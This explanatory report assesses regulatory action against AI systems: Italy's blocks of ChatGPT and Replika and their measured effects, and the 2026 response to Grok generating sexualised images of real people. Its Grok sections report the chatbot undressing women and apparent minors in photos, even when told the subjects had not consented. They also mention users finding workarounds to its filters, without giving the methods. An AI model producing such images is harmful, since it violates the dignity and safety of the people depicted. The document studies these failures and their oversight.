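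Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its main European establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. The Irish authority will presumably take up the original allegations.

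The annulment therefore doesn't show that the Garante was wrong about ChatGPT. It also didn't undo OpenAI's changes. The fine can't have caused those changes, because it came a year and a half after the reopening.

### How programmers fared without ChatGPT

Much of the research on the ban uses data from GitHub, a code-sharing site that records the time of every public contribution, so researchers can compare the same people before and after the block.

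*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses difference-in-differences to compare users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, with more than 36,000 users in total. Its main measure is whether a user produced any output on a given day.

People did so on about 23% of days. The ban increased this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so there was no clear overall effect. However, Italians became about a third less likely to close "issues" (reported bugs or other tasks).

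Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing output rose by about 2 percentage points, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix, but acknowledge that it may instead have distracted them. They counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which would include a veteran programmer who joined in 2019.

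Easter fell just after the study period, which could have affected the results, so the researchers repeated the analysis for the week before Easter in 2022, when there was no ban. They found no similar pattern.

This paper replaced an April 2023 version whose result was much more dramatic. In that version, the economists studied over 8,000 professional GitHub users and found that Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

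Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed developers for much longer and found that losing ChatGPT moderately reduced their activity. The number of times they created projects, saved changes to code or proposed changes to shared projects fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and joining discussions rose by 9.6%.

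| Study | People studied | Comparison countries | Period | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Other European countries | Days around the start of the ban | Down about 50% for two business days, then recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear overall change |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Down 6.4% |

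### Why the estimates disagree

An average fall of 50% is hard to believe, because the average includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT, which was only four months old. If half of Italy's programmers relied on it, all of them would have had to stop working to produce that average. The economists have replaced that result, so people should no longer quote it as an estimate of the ban's effect.

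The first version measured hourly output, while the second mainly measured whether somebody had produced anything that day. A person who wrote half as much code as usual would count as a loss only in the first. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found broadly similar results when they counted the amount of activity, so the change of measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The first version also covered only professionals, and its smaller sample was more vulnerable to chance.

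The length of the study period probably explains part of the gap between no clear change and a 6.4% loss. A programmer who loses access to ChatGPT can spend the next week finishing work that is nearly done, and may only get stuck when a new project begins. Bonabi and colleagues chose a four-month period for this reason. But over four months, a holiday, a strike or a large software project is also more likely to affect one country and not the others.

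The studies also disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised the productivity of less experienced developers the most, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that these developers did better without it. Both could be right if beginners at first benefited from losing a distraction and later were held back by losing its help. The improvement Kreitmeir and Raschky found peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, which fits this explanation but also fits a simpler one, that people found ways around the block.

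Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after it began, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. The studies therefore measure the effect of a ban that some people evaded, which is smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT. If 40% of programmers used ChatGPT and half of them got around the block, only 20% would have lost access, so an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 32% among those people. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their checks that VPNs and switching to other models are unlikely to have affected their results much.

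These figures cover public projects on one website, and companies keep much of their code private, so none of the figures is an estimate of the cost to Italy's economy.

### An implausibly large fall in share prices

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore found that Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as professional and technical services, had stock returns 8.7% lower than those of similar European companies during the ban. Small and new companies did worse than large, established ones.

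The lost work alone can't explain a fall of that size. If the ban had wiped out a month's profit, a company worth 20 times its yearly profit would have lost 1/240 of its value, or about 0.4%. The estimated fall is about twenty times larger. Investors may have feared a permanent ban or stricter rules on AI in general, or something else may have hurt the same companies that month. A recovery in their shares after 28 April would support the explanation that investors' fears caused the fall, though other good news could also have raised the shares.

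The gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell these shares also widened, a sign that some investors knew less than others. The researchers attribute this to small investors losing ChatGPT as a research tool. That is possible, since people could paste a company report into ChatGPT and ask for a summary. But OpenAI had trained it on text from 2021 and earlier, so it had no information about a company's recent results unless users supplied them.

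Jeremy Bertomeu, one of the researchers, criticised the Garante for acting without consulting the people affected or weighing costs against benefits. The complaint about consultation is reasonable, although the Garante was using an emergency procedure. The study measured only costs, so it can't show that they exceeded the benefits.

### Did the block protect anyone's data?

The Garante wanted OpenAI to use data lawfully and protect children. The GitHub and stock market studies didn't measure either, so the best available evidence of whether the order met those aims is what OpenAI changed.

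People in Italy could now read how OpenAI used their data and object to it, which was a real improvement for those who knew they could. Most people whose data OpenAI had collected did not use ChatGPT and had no reason to visit OpenAI's website, so the Garante cared a lot about the media campaign. It thought the campaign was too brief and used the wrong channels to reach the general public. There appear to be no published figures on how many Italians used the forms or how often OpenAI granted their requests.

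The changes did less about the data that OpenAI had already used. None of the nine conditions required it to retrain its models without Italians' data. The Garante lifted the block once OpenAI had named an acceptable kind of legal basis for training, then left the Irish authority to decide whether "legitimate interest" was a valid one. It also referred the problem of false statements about people to the Irish authority, and considered that problem far from solved. The most important legal questions in the case were still open more than three years after the block.

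OpenAI initially did not check whether users were children. It then asked users to declare their age, and later had Yoti check it. Users could scan an identity document, use a credit card, or take a selfie from which software estimated their age. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed. This protected privacy better than giving OpenAI the documents, but the selfie estimates were off by an average of 1.79 years, so the software would often classify a 12-year-old as a teenager.

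The Garante treated OpenAI's age gate as a reason for leniency when it set the fine. However, its finding on age checks concerned the situation on 30 March 2023, before the gate existed, so the decision contains no test of whether the gate kept children out. Testers posing as 12-year-olds could have checked this. The Italian case is therefore good evidence that a block can make a company adopt safeguards quickly, but weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

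### The order against Replika

The Garante was more worried about children and vulnerable adults in the Replika case. Its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) followed press reports of tests in which the app gave minors highly unsuitable answers. The authority confirmed that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block people who said they were underage. App store reviewers also complained of unwanted sexual content. The Garante thought the app's promise to improve users' moods increased the risk to vulnerable people.

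Like the order against ChatGPT, the Replika order limited the processing of data from users in Italy, and its American developer, Luka, responded by blocking access from Italy. In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions, including an age gate, a "cooling-off period" to stop rejected children from immediately trying another birth date, and a way to report inappropriate replies.

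### Did the order end erotic role play?

Around the time of the order, Replika users outside Italy also found that their companions had stopped engaging in erotic role play. Many blamed the Garante, but the evidence that its order caused the change is mixed.

The order did not require Luka to remove erotic content for adults, and it applied only to Italy. Once Luka had blocked Italian users, changing how Replika talked to Americans did not help it comply. Luka also had other reasons to act, since it could read the same press reports and customer complaints as the Garante.

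Luka itself linked its new limit on sexual conversations to the Garante's order. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises a letter of 31 March 2023 in which Luka asked the authority to lift the block and listed the limit among its responses to the order. The limit restricted sexual conversations to people who had been active users on 1 February, the day before the order. But because Luka wanted the block lifted, it had an incentive to present any recent restriction as a response to the Garante.

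The order may have hastened a change that Luka was already considering, or encouraged the company to act before other regulators did. Luka's internal plans from January 2023 would help settle the question. The Garante's influence on the planned Italian version is much clearer. After a hearing in May 2023, Luka promised that users in Italy would get a free version and a paid "romantic" version, both without sexual content, while long-standing users elsewhere kept access to it.

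The change upset many users. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that users felt their companion had become someone else. Those who felt this most strongly were more likely to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one. The study is good evidence that altering a companion app can hurt people who are attached to it, as OpenAI also learned when it removed GPT-4o. It doesn't show how common serious harm was, because the most attached users are also the most likely to speak up.

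If Luka would have removed the feature anyway, the Italian order did not cause this distress. The order directly harmed Italian users, who lost their companions entirely and without warning. No study appears to have followed them. Their experience could have been quite different from that of users abroad, who could still talk to a companion that had changed.

### What a later check found

In July 2023, Luka told the Garante that it had met all six conditions. The Garante later tested the age checks itself, which it does not seem to have done with ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it reported several faults:

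- A child could register with a false birth date, then enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app.
- A rejected child could get around the 24-hour cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and giving a different email address, even an invented one.
- The software reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then merely asked them to confirm that they were adults.

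Each safeguard existed, so a regulator that relied on Luka's letter would have concluded that the company had complied. However, a determined 12-year-old could have got around the cooling-off period in a few minutes. The Garante also found that users could report inappropriate replies, but it could not tell what Luka did with the reports.

Luka had revised its privacy policy to give a legal basis for each use of data and to make clear that the app was for adults. But the policy was still available only in English, and it did not specify how long the company kept people's data. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults.

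The Garante also fined Luka €5 million and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model, according to the Garante's press release *AI*. Luka challenged the decision in court. The ruling in OpenAI's favour may not help Luka much, because that case depended on OpenAI's recognised establishment in Ireland. Luka had told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, but did not give the name or address of a Dutch company.

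## Restricting Grok's sexualised images

When people began using Grok to undress strangers in photographs at the end of 2025, most governments opened investigations but left the chatbot running. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, had cut off two other chatbots before negotiating. Meanwhile, X, the social network that hosts Grok, tightened its rules twice in a week. Outsiders could measure the results better than usual because Grok posted its pictures in public.

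### Two restrictions in a week

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own account on X. Until January 2026, anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

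The dates below come mainly from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, and from Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities opened an investigation |
| 5 January | Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
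| 9 January | X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation |
| 14 and 15 January | X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing |

Conger and colleagues date the paid limit to 8 January, probably because of the time difference. India's technology ministry also told X to remove unlawful content, review how Grok worked and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

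### What AI Forensics measured

For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) gathered 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. About 8,500 users had requested them. A Google model labelled each image, and 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Of those people, 81% were women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions. A check of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it would reveal large errors in the model's labelling but not a slight bias.

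About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

The labels describe clothing and don't show whether the person pictured consented. Some users may have asked for swimsuit pictures of themselves or of invented people. Of the replies that mentioned Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster, which suggests that few users asked for pictures of themselves, but that figure also includes replies that only asked Grok a question.

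The group measured again on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire. Its brief doesn't give the size of the second sample, but even with only 100 images, chance could not explain a fall from half to a tenth. The users had also changed. Verified accounts, which on X belong mostly to paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the paid limit and virtually all of them afterwards.

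### Two estimates of the total

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches and campaigns against online hate, each estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
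| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH, also using AI, counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled up the result. CCDH's sample of 20,000 images has a sampling error of under one percentage point, so the gap between 41% and 65% comes mostly from what each organisation counted. CCDH included men and children, and it treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

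CCDH has been in a legal dispute with Musk since he sued it in 2023, so the lower Times figure is a useful check. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third analysis, in which the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 such images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, similar to the Times estimate's average of 200,000.

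The estimate for children is much less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates this evidence by writing that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The true number could be lower, and CCDH's definition could include a picture of a child in a swimsuit, which isn't necessarily illegal.

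### A falling share and a rising count

AI Forensics measured a share, while the Times and CCDH also estimated a count. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot posts 10,000 images a day, half of them sexualised:

| | Images a day | Share sexualised | Sexualised images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| New filter, same use | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
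| New filter, ten times the use | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Paywall, no filter | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |

In the third row, the share has fallen by four-fifths, but twice as many people may be finding sexualised pictures of themselves online. In the last row, the company has removed four-fifths of the sexualised images, but the share hasn't changed.

Grok's real traffic varied at least this much. It posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture, about 35,000 a day, and about 490,000 a day over the next nine days. AI Forensics drew its first sample mostly from the quieter period. If 53% of Grok's images then showed people in minimal attire, it was posting about 18,000 such images a day. If it was still posting 490,000 images a day on 13 January, a 10% share would have meant 49,000 such images, well over twice as many.

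The daily count had fallen below its late-December level only if Grok was posting fewer than about 184,000 images a day in total. It probably was, because Conger and colleagues report that the paid limit significantly reduced the number of images, but the percentages from AI Forensics can't confirm this.

### Which measure lowered the share?

On 14 and 15 January, X announced its ban on revealing pictures, after AI Forensics had already collected most or all of its second sample. The ban therefore can't explain the fall unless X put it into effect before announcing it. AI Forensics infers only that X had put "some safeguards" in place by the time of the second sample, and its data can't support a stronger conclusion.

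The paid limit could have lowered the share of images showing people in minimal attire by changing who was asking. If that share was only 10% among verified users before the limit, it must have been about 65% among other users, because 0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% is roughly 53%. A gap that large between paying and non-paying users is hard to believe. AI Forensics could check by comparing the two groups in its first sample.

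Limiting the feature to paying users better explains the fall in volume. If verified users had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, Grok would have posted 78% fewer images. Some people presumably subscribed to get the feature back, which would make the reduction smaller.

Two other explanations don't involve any new safeguard. The craze that Musk's picture had started may have faded. X may also have been deleting offending images faster. Bouchaud found most of the December content still online in early January, but if X was removing such images within hours by the middle of the month, a later sample would contain fewer of them even if Grok were still making them.

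The regulators' contribution is just as hard to determine. The paid limit took effect at Ofcom's deadline, and X announced its wider ban two days after Ofcom opened its case, which suggests that official pressure mattered. But X also faced pressure from several other governments and intense public anger, and it had commercial reasons to resist restrictions. On 6 January, its head of product announced record engagement. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's growth and features.

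The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks would be easier to evaluate. Researchers could compare requests from users in those countries with requests from similar neighbouring countries before and after 12 January, allowing for people who evaded the blocks, as many Italians had. That would measure how far the blocks restrained local users, but not how well they protected Indonesian women, because people in other countries could still alter their photos.

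The ban X announced changed Grok's behaviour. Conger and colleagues report that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X seems to have restricted particular garments more than revealing images in general.

### Grok's website and app

Neither restriction applied to Grok's own website and app. After the paid limit took effect, CIR, an organisation that investigates online abuse, found that the website would still undress people in photos without requiring a login, a bank card or proof of age. According to CIR's *Grok'd*, a staff member used it to put themselves in a bikini in a childhood photo.

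The material there was also more explicit than on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. On 19 January, it was still finding synthetic images and videos of people who appeared to be minors, which it passed to the French authorities.

This is good evidence that users could get around the restrictions, but weaker evidence of displacement. WIRED and AI Forensics had reported on explicit material from Grok's website on 7 January, before X restricted anything, so many of those users had not moved there from X. Measuring displacement would require the site's traffic data from before and after 9 January, which xAI has. The harm may also differ. A picture made in private doesn't appear under the victim's post, where her friends and colleagues will see it, but it may be far more explicit, and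 the user can share it later.

AI Forensics objects to the paywall because X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". CIR agrees that this is a danger, but points out that paying users are easier to trace and find it harder to return after a ban. CIR is right in principle, but traceability only deters people if X acts on it and if they can't use Grok anonymously elsewhere, as they could on Grok's website.

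A simple phrase filter might have done more. CIR collected about 1,600 requests during one hour on 7 January, and more than half contained similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade somebody. CIR found the requests by keyword search, which exaggerates the repetition. Determined users would also have adapted. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children. Still, blocking the most common phrases would have stopped many casual users with little effort.

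Fixing Grok completely would not have removed all sexualised images from X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that the problem on X extends far beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into it.

### Retests after the pledge

Reuters reporters tested Grok in two rounds. In the second, it produced sexualised images in response to 29 of 43 prompts (67%), a lower rate than in the first. Reuters couldn't tell whether X had changed something or the difference was due to chance. With so few prompts, the true rate for such requests could be anywhere from about 52% to 80%. Grok complied even when the reporters told it that the people in the photos had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

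Reuters chose prompts meant to expose a failure, so the 67% doesn't measure how often Grok fails in ordinary use. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time. That comparison is more informative, because it shows that a company could build a model to recognise such prompts.

In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some of these images may date from before January, so the finding is better evidence that xAI failed to remove images than that it failed to stop new ones. WIRED also reported that Gemini, a rival model, refused one request but eventually produced a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

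X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk warned on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI's terms of service also make users responsible for what they generate. Neither company answered Reuters' questions about what it had changed between the two tests.

Punishing users is reasonable, but xAI is also responsible. AI Forensics points out that plain requests worked on Grok without any tricks. xAI had also introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025, so it could have foreseen that people would try this with photos of real women. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

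### Investigations without a verdict

Nine months after Ofcom opened its case, it had made no finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, explains that Ofcom is still gathering evidence and has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It has set aside the duties to protect children from harmful material, without deciding whether X had met them. If Ofcom rules against X, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

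X did immediately fix one fault that Ofcom discovered, which let some accounts see pornography without verifying their age. But Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X also met targets for reviewing reports of hate and terrorist content faster, but this is not evidence about Grok either.

Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, was more positive when he appeared before MPs on 20 October. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he cited X as an early example of a company that "has changed". He gave no figures, though he said Ofcom ought to share some metrics. He also admitted that Ofcom had not known what Grok was doing until it investigated.

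Ofcom has little power over the standalone version of Grok. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with one another on the service, if the chatbot found them by searching the internet, or if they are pornographic. The Act's rules on pornographic images require age checks but don't let Ofcom investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images. Britain's data protection regulator has more scope to act, and on 3 February it opened its own investigation into X and xAI under the same kind of law that Italy's regulator had used against ChatGPT and Replika.

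The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and had not reached a decision by early December. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

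### The EU ban on nudification tools

An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers any realistic picture, video or recording that shows a recognisable person's intimate parts or places them in a sexually explicit scene, unless the person has explicitly consented. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026).

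The EU ban on nudification apps also covers general-purpose tools. Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). An image generator like Grok therefore needs working filters even if its maker never advertised it for undressing people.

Under the ban's definition, however, much of what Grok posted in January might still be legal, because a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini doesn't show her intimate parts. AI Forensics had warned months earlier that laws limited to explicit content miss other humiliating images, such as one edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. British law on sharing sexualised images goes somewhat further, since CIR reports that it covers people shown in underwear or see-through clothing.

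The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This shows that their operators had not rushed to comply, but one day is too short to judge a law, and a site can be accessible without serving anyone. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta, which help people find these tools, how they keep such apps from spreading.

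### New rules or old ones?

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition before enforcing the laws it already had. She asks how the Commission will deal with disinformation or addictive design, where people disagree much more about what is harmful, if it can't get results in a case about sexual images of children. The US government is also pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly, she adds, and a new law does nothing to relieve that pressure.

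She is right about Grok's account on X, because X already had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, and the Commission could have acted on that duty without a new law. Ofcom has shown that existing powers can work against smaller sites. By January 2026 it had fined a nudification site for inadequate age checks, and some other high-risk sites had stopped serving British users.

Her argument is weaker for Grok's website and app. AI Forensics notes that the DSA doesn't currently cover them, and Ofcom has faced a similar limit in Britain. The EU ban applies to an AI system wherever people use it, so it covers the website and app, which even stricter DSA enforcement could not have done.

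Under the new law, somebody will still need to check whether the safeguards work. A regulator could run Reuters' test with a few thousand prompts instead of 43, using photos of consenting volunteers. It would have to send the same prompts to Grok's account on X, the website and the app, and repeat the test after each update. To find out whether people had moved to other tools, it would also need data on European traffic to the nudification sites before and after 2 December.
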